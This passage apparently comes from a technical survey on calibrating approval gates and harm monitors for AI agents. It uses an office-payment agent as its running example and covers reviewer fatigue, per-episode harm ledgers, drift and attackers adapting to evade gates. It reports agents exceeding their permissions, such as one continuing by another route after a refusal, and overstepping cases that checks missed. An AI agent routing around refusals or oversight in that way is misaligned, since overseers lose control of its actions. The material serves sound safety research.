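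Zhang and colleagues also matched the check to whether someone could undo the action. Reversible changes could go to the sandbox, and irreversible actions with a high cost could go to a person. They simulated runs of 20 actions each and gave every method the same computing budget:

| Rule for choosing checks | Runs with a severe error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error only | 14.75% | 6.9% |
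| Probability × cost | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| Lowest total cost (CASEL) | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0% |
| CASEL with a harm budget for each run | 11.82% | 4.3% |

Most of the benefit came from using the sandbox and the person where each fits, since the rate more than doubled when verification was the only check. Comparing the cost of each option reduced harm about as much as ranking actions by p × c, with about 30% fewer approvals.

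Giving each run a harm budget made results worse for the same amount of computing. The system added up the expected harm of the actions it had executed directly, and once the total reached the budget, it checked every further action. The budget tended to run out late in a run, so the system used its checks on low-risk actions. The harm estimates were also too low on 54% of the directly executed steps. A running total works better when it tracks something the system can observe, such as the money it has already paid out.

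They also tried to certify a limit on the loss per directly executed action, but the statistical margin kept the certified limit well above the true loss. With 40,000 calibration records, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality was about 0.010. The lowest limit they could certify was 0.014, although the true loss there was only 0.0035. With 160,000 records, the lowest limit they could reliably certify was 0.009.

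Much of that margin comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't get tighter when nearly all losses are zero, as they are here. With the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, the 40,000 records could probably have supported a limit of around 0.0065. The office agent would need about 78,000 executed actions to reduce a Hoeffding margin to 0.005.

These results all depend on constants that Zhang and colleagues assumed. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, severe errors rose from 7.02% to 21.0% of runs. Their ranking of the methods barely changed, but a company needs to know the actual rate of severe errors. The most doubtful assumption is that people miss only 4% of errors.

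### How many harmful actions people approve

RCIP assumes that a robot that asks for help never takes a wrong action, and the office example has so far assumed the same. Recent experiments suggest that this assumption is far from true for the approval prompts that AI agents use.

The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask the user before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study, and in each session replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, so γ was about 86%. In normal use, people approve 97% of these prompts, though most of the commands are presumably safe. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. The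 testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with something to lose may be more careful.

Hossain and colleagues found that the prompt itself strongly affects how often people approve actions they should reject. They had 80 volunteers judge 960 proposed actions, half of which violated the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the violations. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed exactly what the agent would do, 32.5% when it also showed the original instructions and a full log, and 24.2% when it used the same facts to spell out the consequence. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. The volunteers probably also looked harder than someone who rarely sees a violation, since half of the actions they judged were violations.

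In Yan's study, people without a software background approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for. These actions were milder than a dangerous command, and people may have wanted some of the ones they approved. For example, 88.2% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

The table shows the probability of harm above which a question is worth asking at q = 1, assuming these rates hold for the office agent.

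| Harmful actions people approve (γ) | Ask about an irreversible error above | Ask about a moderate error above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (perfect helper) | 1% | 10% |
| 24% (Hossain and colleagues, best prompt) | 1.3% | 13% |
| 40% (Yan, every action needs approval) | 1.7% | 17% |
| 55% (Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt) | 2.2% | 22% |
| 86% (Anthropic) | 7.4% | 74% |

A slower prompt can be worth the extra time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the best prompt took 33 seconds and the conventional one took 16. At five minutes per unit, the extra 17 seconds equal about 0.06 units. The slower prompt prevents 31% more of the harm, so it is worth using whenever the expected harm is above about 0.2 units. The company has no reason to ask about actions with less expected harm than that.

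Careful reviewers also refuse more good actions. The volunteers turned down 8.3% of the legitimate requests with the conventional prompt and 14.2% with the best one. At τ = 0.6, the higher rate would mean refusing eight or nine of the office agent's 60 harmless requests, and someone would have to redo that work. An agent may also work around a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route.

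### When more questions let more harm through

If γ were a fixed number, the company could keep its guarantee by counting a loss of γw whenever the agent asks. The ten irreversible, 30 moderate and 100 minor errors in the calibration set add up to 1,400 units of harm. At τ = 0.6, the agent makes errors worth 240 units without asking and asks about the other 1,160, so the total harm is 240 + 1,160γ. CRC allows 400 units in 999 cases, so τ = 0.6 meets the limit only if γ is below 13.8%. At γ = 24%, the company would have to lower τ to 0.4. At γ = 40%, the harm would be 560 units even if the agent asked about everything, which is over the limit.

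However, γ probably rises with the number of questions. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a refusal rate of 5%, a question about an irreversible error is worth asking only if the probability of harm is above 20%.

Code reviewers drift more slowly toward approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell. The agents may have improved over that time, which the data can't rule out because they don't measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same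 reviewers, confirmed that approval rose gradually but found that their comments stayed as specific and varied as before. Nobody knows how many more errors, if any, the reviewers missed as their approval rate rose.

Asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Some of Yan's participants could write standing rules in advance, such as "never spend money" or "ask before deleting". This cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants still approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, even though they had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who tire with each prompt, and the best policy depended on how quickly they were assumed to tire.

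To see how raising γ affects the guarantee, suppose the office's reviewers let through one more percentage point of harm for every 15 requests in the 999 cases. Nobody has measured this relationship for an office, so the numbers are only an illustration.

| τ | Requests | γ | Harm by the agent alone | Harm people approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 999 | 67% | 0 | 932 | 932 |
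| 0.2 | 499 | 33% | 5 | 464 | 469 |
| 0.4 | 299 | 20% | 50 | 269 | 319 |
| 0.6 | 149 | 10% | 240 | 115 | 355 |
| 0.8 | 49 | 3% | 670 | 24 | 694 |
| 1.0 | 0 | – | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |

Below 0.4, a stricter threshold causes more harm. CRC's proof fails again because the loss can now fall as τ rises. CRC's fallback of asking about everything causes nearly twice the harm the company accepts.

The company can't detect this problem from existing records. If it had logged what its employees approved while the agent ran at τ = 0.6, those approvals would reflect 149 requests and a γ of 10%. Using them to estimate the total at τ = 0.2 would give about 145 units instead of 469. The harm in one case also depends on how many other cases the agent has asked about, so the company can't calculate each case's loss separately, as the calibration rule requires.

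Reviewers who find the questions unbearable may stop answering them, which brings γ to 100%. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had switched to automatic approval, and the alternative was often hundreds of prompts per session. Adding prompts can make this worse and still let destructive tools run without approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) studied tools that agents can call from different applications, where both the application and the tool's provider can ask the user to confirm. If every application displayed the providers' requests, users would be asked about 82.6% of the tools that carry a warning but do no damage, up from 32.5%, and 56.7% of the destructive tools would still run without approval.

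### Measuring and protecting the reviewers

The company has to measure γ from outcomes, because reviewers can't judge it themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked an AI agent's work, and their confidence was the same on every task even though the share of defects they found varied widely.

The company can copy Anthropic's method and plant harmful proposals among the real ones, blocking them so that approval has no effect. To show with 95% confidence that γ is below the 13.8% that τ = 0.6 requires, it needs 21 planted cases, all refused by the reviewers. It should spread these over the day and use severe cases, since those dominate the total. To compare thresholds, it has to run the agent at each one for a while, with employees answering requests at the resulting rate, and then test each threshold separately, as LTT allows. Between tests, it can watch for a falling rate of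 disagreement and move people between tasks, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests.

The agent could also ask less when its reviewer is tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then declines with every case. A system that accounted for this when choosing between the expert and the AI was more accurate than systems that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. Asking less works when the AI's own answer is nearly as good as the expert's, as with routine images. For a possible irreversible payment, the office agent should wait until the next morning or ask another employee.

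Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers mostly approved, and its rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had overstepped in real use, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, while a stricter first stage on its own missed only 6.6% of oversteps but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A wrong block does little harm in this system, since the agent usually tries a safer route without interrupting anyone.

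For the office agent, an automatic check could handle most of the 149 requests and leave the employees a few dozen that deserve attention. The company should keep its list of actions that always need approval, and Anthropic recommends that users keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

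## Agents that take many steps

So far the office company has treated each proposed action as a separate case. But the agent works on tasks, such as paying the month's invoices, and a task may take 20 actions that build on one another. An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task. The rate of harm per episode can be high even when the rate per action is low.

### Harm per step and harm per episode

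Suppose every episode has 20 actions, and 10% of episodes contain one harmful action. Then one action in 200 is harmful, or 0.5%, which the company's budget of 0.005 allows even if every error is irreversible. In that case, an employee who gives the agent ten tasks a week would see a leaked file or a lost payment about once a week, while the company could truthfully report one irreversible error per 200 actions.

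If episodes have K actions and a share r of all actions is harmful, the share of episodes with harm lies between r and K × r. It is r if every action in the bad episodes is harmful, and K × r if each bad episode contains a single harmful action. If harmful actions occur independently at a rate of 0.5% per action, 9.5% of 20-action episodes contain at least one. Feng and colleagues give 1% per action as an example setting for their phone agent, which would permit harm in up to 20% of 20-action tasks.

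A developer who has only a separate error limit for each stage must assume the worst case, in which the limits add up. If each of K stages has an error limit of α, the limit for the whole run is K × α, so a 10% limit on a three-stage run leaves about 3.3% per stage. This is stricter than necessary when the same hard cases cause errors at several stages, but the developer can prove that only by checking whole runs. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested such a check on agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. The check gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the sum of the stage limits with a large enough sample, but a looser one with a small sample.

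The rate per step also falls when the agent takes more harmless steps. An agent that rereads each file twice before sending it has a lower harm rate per step than one that doesn't, even if both leak the same number of files.

The rate per step is still the right measure for total damage. A budget of 0.5 cost units per action allows an average of 10 units per 20-action episode, no matter how the errors cluster. The company needs a limit per episode if one bad action ruins the whole task, or if the people who rely on the agent count tasks rather than actions.

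### A ledger of harm for the whole run

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on whole episodes. Its basic method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), checks every tool call before it runs. A scorer gives the call a risk score, and the call runs only if the score is at most τ. The first call that scores above τ ends the agent's run, and a person or a sandbox takes over.

A harm ledger records the harmful events in all the actions that ran before the stop. The developer decides in advance which events count. In the experiments, these were leaks of private data and financial, irreversible, social and security events. An episode has a loss of 1 if its ledger contains any event and 0 otherwise. The ledger can record harm that isn't apparent from any single action. For example, an agent may read a private certificate, copy a field into a note and later email the note to an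 outsider, which is a leak only because of what the agent read earlier.

An event stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage, so the loss never falls as the run goes on. A higher τ can only make a run longer, so the loss never falls as τ rises either, and conformal risk control (CRC) applies. (The running total that Zhang and colleagues tried was different, because it added up estimates of future harm.)

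To calibrate the gate, the developer collects n logged episodes in which the agent ran without one. For each candidate threshold, the developer replays each log up to the first call that the gate would have stopped and checks the ledger at that point. CARB then picks the largest τ for which

$$\frac{\text{episodes with harm before the stop} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

If the episodes are exchangeable, the probability that a new episode causes a recorded harm is at most α, averaged over calibration sets. Actions within an episode can depend on one another in any way. The candidate thresholds include a stop-all threshold, at which the agent takes no action and the loss is zero. The rule requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is now the number of calibration episodes.

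Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, using 984 episodes from each of two language models. They split the episodes into calibration and test halves 200 times. For comparison, they also calibrated a gate on harm per step, where an episode with harm had a loss of 1 divided by the number of executed actions. The table shows the share of test episodes with harm. In the last three columns, the scorer saw the proposed call and a random selection of earlier records.

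| Model | Budget | No gate | Gate calibrated per step | Gate calibrated per episode | Episodes it stopped | Tasks it let the agent complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 22.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

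At three of the four points, the gate calibrated per step left as much harm as no gate at all. Its scorer's only input was the proposed call, so the comparison changes the scorer as well as the calibration. But the scorer can't explain those three results, because harm per step without a gate was already low enough, at 2.7% for Qwen2.5 and 4.4% for Qwen3, that calibration didn't require the gate to stop any actions. Judging from the figures, harmful episodes lasted only about five actions. The rate per step would understate harm per episode even more in 20-step episodes.

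The per-episode limit sharply reduced task completion. Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of tasks without a gate and 16.8% with a 5% budget. Qwen3 did harm more often, and with the same budget the gate stopped nearly every episode. Some completed tasks also contained harm, so all of these completion rates overstate the useful work.

G-CARB gives the scorer only the records that connect a private source to the proposed call. It finds these by linking earlier records to later ones that share an identifier or an exact piece of text. The ledger still covers every executed action. Compared with a scorer given the full history, G-CARB raised task completion by 10.2 percentage points for Qwen2.5 at a 5% budget and by 8.1 points for Qwen3 at a 10% budget, while using about half as many records.

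A random selection of the same size did just as well, so the links didn't help on AgentDojo. The scorer adds points for any private record it sees, even an unrelated one, so dropping records prevents unnecessary stops. The links did help in runs that the team constructed for the purpose. Of 240 harmless runs that resembled leaks, G-CARB stopped none, using the full history stopped a third, and using a random selection stopped two thirds. All three methods stopped every real leak.

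The guarantee covers only what the ledger records. Nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors, and it detects leaks by exact matches, so it could miss a secret that an agent paraphrased.

### Why twenty actions are not twenty cases

The office company's 999 calibration actions would come from about 50 episodes of 20 actions. With 50 episodes, CARB can't support a limit below 1/51, or about 2% of episodes. A 0.5% limit needs 199 episodes, which is nearly 4,000 actions.

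If the company tried to avoid this by keeping its limit per action and counting all the actions, it would break the calibration rule's assumption that cases are exchangeable, because actions from one episode resemble each other more than they resemble actions from another. *ENCP* explains why the assumption fails for robots that follow directions: the steps share a history, episodes differ in length, and each action affects what the agent sees next.

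Suppose that in 2% of episodes the agent works from an outdated supplier list, and all 20 of its actions are irreversible errors. The true harm rate is then 2% of actions, four times the 0.5% budget. A calibration set of 50 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no such episode. In that case all 1,000 calibration actions are harmless, and the rule lets the agent act. Otherwise the set contains at least 20 errors, and the rule makes the agent ask. If asking does no harm, the expected loss is 36% of 2%, or 0.73%, so the guarantee fails. If the 1,000 actions were independent, the set would almost certainly contain enough errors for the rule to make the agent ask.

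One fix is to keep a single random action from each episode. Zhang and colleagues did this when they tested their certified limits, drawing one step from each of 40,000 simulated runs. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* used every field from every episode and acknowledges that its counts can overstate the evidence, so the lowest limits it reports for target fields, 0.2% to 0.7%, are probably too optimistic.

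A single draw leaves most of the labels unused, and another draw may give a different threshold. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) repeats the draw many times and averages the results, but this doubles the proven error limit from α to 2α. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends conformal prediction to grouped data directly. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers a new group from which some observations are already available. This resembles an agent halfway through an episode, provided someone has already labelled its earlier actions.

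With CRC, the company can use all the labels more simply by treating each episode's average loss per action as one case. This loss is between 0 and 1, and for a fixed set of logged actions it never falls as τ rises. But n is still 50, so the smallest possible budget is still about 2%. If the company has plenty of logs but can afford only 999 labels, it should label one action from each of 999 episodes.

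The company can get a guarantee about whole episodes by calibrating on the worst step of each one. *ENCP* takes the highest score given to a correct action in each episode and applies the quantile rule to these maxima. The resulting sets contain the correct action at every step of a new episode with probability at least 1 − α. In random splits of the same data, coverage was within 0.17 percentage points of the target on average, while calibrating on pooled steps missed the target in most settings. KnowNo and RCIP, the robot planners described earlier, also calibrate over whole sequences.

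*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' confidence matched their success in runs of up to 50 steps. Errors at different steps were correlated, and figures pooled across steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. A threshold calibrated on pooled steps could therefore be about right for the first few actions and too loose for the last ones.

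### When the gate changes what happens next

A replayed log shows what the agent did without a gate. This is enough for CARB, because the gate ends the run at the first stop and nothing after that counts. Yu and colleagues proved that the replay matches live use if the gate has no effect on the agent or its environment before it stops the run, and if it sees the same information live as in the log. The agent and its environment must also behave as they did when the developer recorded the logs. A gate that warns the agent, edits its instructions or lets it try again breaks these conditions.

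Replaying a log can overstate or understate the harm after the office agent's first request for help, because the answer can change what the agent does next. Suppose the agent proposes to pay an invoice into a closed account, and the bookkeeper corrects the account number. The agent may then use the right number for the next ten payments, all of which have the wrong number in the log. If the bookkeeper instead refuses an email, the agent may share the same file through a link, an action the log doesn't contain.

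Logs from a gated agent have a similar limit. If the company recorded its episodes at τ = 0.4, it can replay them for stricter thresholds, since the run would have stopped earlier. It can't learn what would have happened at 0.6, because the agent never took those riskier actions. CARB therefore needs ungated logs, but an ungated office agent would cause the harm the company wants to prevent. The company would have to record the logs in a sandbox with invented customers and money, and exchangeability would then depend on how closely the sandbox resembles the office.

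The company can end the agent's run at its first question and have an employee finish the task, which keeps CARB's guarantee but wastes much of the agent's work. Or it can run the agent in the sandbox at each candidate threshold, with someone answering its questions, and apply learn-then-test, as Liu and colleagues did with their robot.

### A safe agent as a limit on a new one

The same problem arises when the company replaces the agent, because the records describe what the old one did. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026, ICML) uses the old agent to decide how far the new one may depart from it.

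A policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The developer has a safe policy whose average loss is known to be within α, and a new policy trained to perform better. The combined policy is

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \ \propto\ \min\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\ \beta\, \pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\},$$

where x is the situation, a is an action and β limits how much more likely the new policy can make an action than the safe one did. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. A tiny β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

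To choose β, the developer reweights the safe policy's records. An action that the combined policy would take twice as often counts twice. Suppose the old office agent paid a new recipient without asking in 10 of 1,000 cases, and one of these payments was a disaster. If the new agent would make such payments twice as often, that disaster contributes about 2/1,000 to the average loss. The unseen case could be a disaster of the same kind, so the rule adds another 2/1,000. The total of 0.004 is within the budget of 0.005. If the new agent would make such payments three times as often, the total would be 0.006, which is over the budget. The method starts from the smallest β and raises it until the weighted loss exceeds α.

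The expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B - \alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced by another. For the office agent, an ε of just 1% would add about 0.01, twice the budget. The proof also assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues approximate because exact ones take too long to compute.

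Their experiments cover three kinds of task:

- In medical question answering, the system removed doubtful claims from a model's answers and limited the share of remaining claims that were false. This share can rise or fall as the filter gets stricter, so ordinary CRC doesn't apply. A version of the method without the safe policy kept it at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, which included learn-then-test.
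- In active learning, a model chose which data points to add to its training set, and some choices were off limits. With a 20% limit on forbidden choices, the method kept to the limit on all three datasets while prediction error fell.
- In sequence optimization, a small language model proposed strings in an artificial problem that imitates the design of proteins. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became invalid. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

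These limits are much looser than an office could accept for irreversible errors, and none of the tests involved an agent with tools. The method also assumes that situations come from a stable source, but an agent's own actions change the situations it meets later in an episode. The company could treat a whole episode as one action, but then the probability ratios for the steps multiply. If the new agent is 20% more likely than the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is about 38 times as likely to produce the whole episode, and a few records would dominate the estimate.

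### Correcting the threshold after each loss

Conformal Decision Theory needs neither exchangeable cases nor a calibration set. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the threshold after every case, as the online rule for CVaR does, but use the plain loss:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + \gamma(\alpha - L),$$

where γ is again the step size. The rule needs some safe threshold τ_safe. If τ stays at or below this value for m cases in a row, the average loss over those cases must be within the budget. Then, whatever the data, even if an adversary picks them, the average loss over the first T cases is at most

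$$\alpha + \frac{(\tau_1 - \tau_{\text{safe}})/\gamma + m}{T},$$

where τ₁ is the starting threshold. This is a statement about losses that have occurred, whereas CRC limits the expected loss of the next case.

Suppose the office agent starts at τ = 0.6 with γ = 0.1. A threshold of 0 makes it ask every time, so τ_safe = 0 and m = 1. The fraction is then 7/T, so the agent can make up to seven more irreversible errors than the budget allows, however long it runs. With γ = 1, the excess is less than two errors, but a single error makes the agent ask about each of the next 79 actions.

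The threshold τ also keeps rising while the agent does no harm. After 10,000 harmless actions with γ = 0.1, it would be 5.6, and the agent could make about 46 irreversible errors in a row before it asked about anything. The company can prevent this by capping τ at 1. The upper limit on the average loss still holds, because the cap can only make the agent more cautious.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule in three simulations. On a conveyor belt, it adjusted the speed to keep failed grasps at 5% and did as well as a controller that knew the true failure rates. In stock trading, it kept yearly losses within 25% whether the price forecasts were good or bad. In the third, a robot had to cross a crowded square while staying at least two metres from the nearest person on average. It reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds at the three largest step sizes, compared with 25 to 27 seconds for a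 planner that steered around conformal prediction sets. At the smallest step size, it stayed 3.3 metres away on average, well above the target, but collided with someone.

Like the CVaR rule, this one reacts only after a loss. It therefore suits failed grasps and trading losses, which later cases can make up for, but not collisions or leaked files. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* also applies its argument for prevention to monitoring. It models an irreversible action as an event that takes no time, so a monitor has no chance to react. The operator can remove the action or delay its effect. Holding each of the office agent's payments for a day makes a mistaken payment reversible by giving an employee time to cancel it.

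### Changed tools and hostile inputs

An agent's surroundings can change while the agent stays the same, as when a supplier redesigns its invoices or a search tool starts to return older documents. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates agents that retrieve documents and call tools under this kind of drift. The method scores each step and combines the scores into one for the whole run, so that step scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The system accepts the run if its score is below a threshold and otherwise intervenes, for example by sending the case to a person.

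To allow for drift, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones. The expected loss is then at most α plus a term that grows with the remaining difference between old and new runs. The size of that term depends on a constant that the developer has to estimate, and the term may not account for changes that the chosen features of a run don't capture.

In the most realistic test, an agent answered questions by fetching passages and sometimes calling a counting tool, and the second half of the questions was much harder. The target loss was 8%. On the harder half, a fixed threshold on whole runs gave a loss of 22.9%, and a threshold on the final answer alone gave 35.5%. The full method gave 5.5%, but it intervened in 86.4% of cases.

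The 5.5% is a share of all tasks, because an intervention counts as zero loss. The loss was low because the method intervened on all but 13.6% of tasks, and about 40% of the tasks it let through had failed. In a separate test, the team estimated the allowance for drift and sampling error at 0.675, more than eight times the target, so the bound guaranteed almost nothing. The method also scores a complete run, which suits an agent that only gives an answer at the end, but an office agent would already have sent the payments by then.

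Hostile inputs are worse than drift because attackers adapt to the calibration. An attacker who learns which messages get low risk scores will send more of them, so new cases differ from the calibration set where the gate is weakest. This is why *Beyond Aggregate Risk* uses the word "certificate" only when the data are exchangeable or after recalibration, and calls its other results empirical.

Ordinary accuracy can look acceptable while the guarantee fails. When Li tested calibrated traffic classifiers on data from another network, the prediction sets missed the right answer every time in all 12 tests, although one classifier's top answer was still right 78% of the time. At least 96% of the sets were empty, which an operator can see without labels. The office company can similarly watch how often its agent asks for help. At τ = 0.6 the agent asks for help on 15% of its actions, so a jump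 to 40% or a fall to 2% would mean that something has changed, though a careful attacker would avoid causing such a shift.

The company should therefore also recalibrate on recent episodes, and always after it changes the agent's model or tools. Rare harms limit how quickly it can do this. At 100 actions a day, the agent completes five episodes a day, so a month gives 150 episodes, which allows a limit no stricter than 0.66% of episodes. If the agent's work changes in less than a month, no calibration set will be both recent and large enough for a stricter limit.

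Between calibrations, the company can monitor harm. Opoku and Banahene describe an alarm that works like the betting test for thresholds, except that the bettor wins when harm exceeds the budget. The operator can check it after every action, and the chance that it ever goes off while harm is within budget is at most a chosen δ. If the company's limit for irreversible errors is 0.5% and the true rate rises to 2%, an alarm tuned to 2% with δ = 5% would go off after roughly 250 actions, when the agent had already made about five irreversible errors.

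An alarm on minor errors would go off after much less harm. If the limit on minor errors is 4% of actions and the true rate doubles, the alarm would take about 200 actions and 16 minor errors to go off, for a total loss of 16 units instead of 500. It helps only when the same cause produces both kinds of error, as a changed invoice layout might. It would miss a fraud that doesn't also cause more minor errors.

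When an alarm goes off, the company needs a fallback that is safe without calibration. CARB's stop-all threshold, at which the agent takes no actions and employees do the tasks themselves, is better than asking about every action, because tired reviewers approve more harmful actions. The company should test the stop-all threshold before it needs it, because employees who haven't paid an invoice in a year may no longer know how, and someone has to complete or cancel any payments that are half finished when the agent stops.
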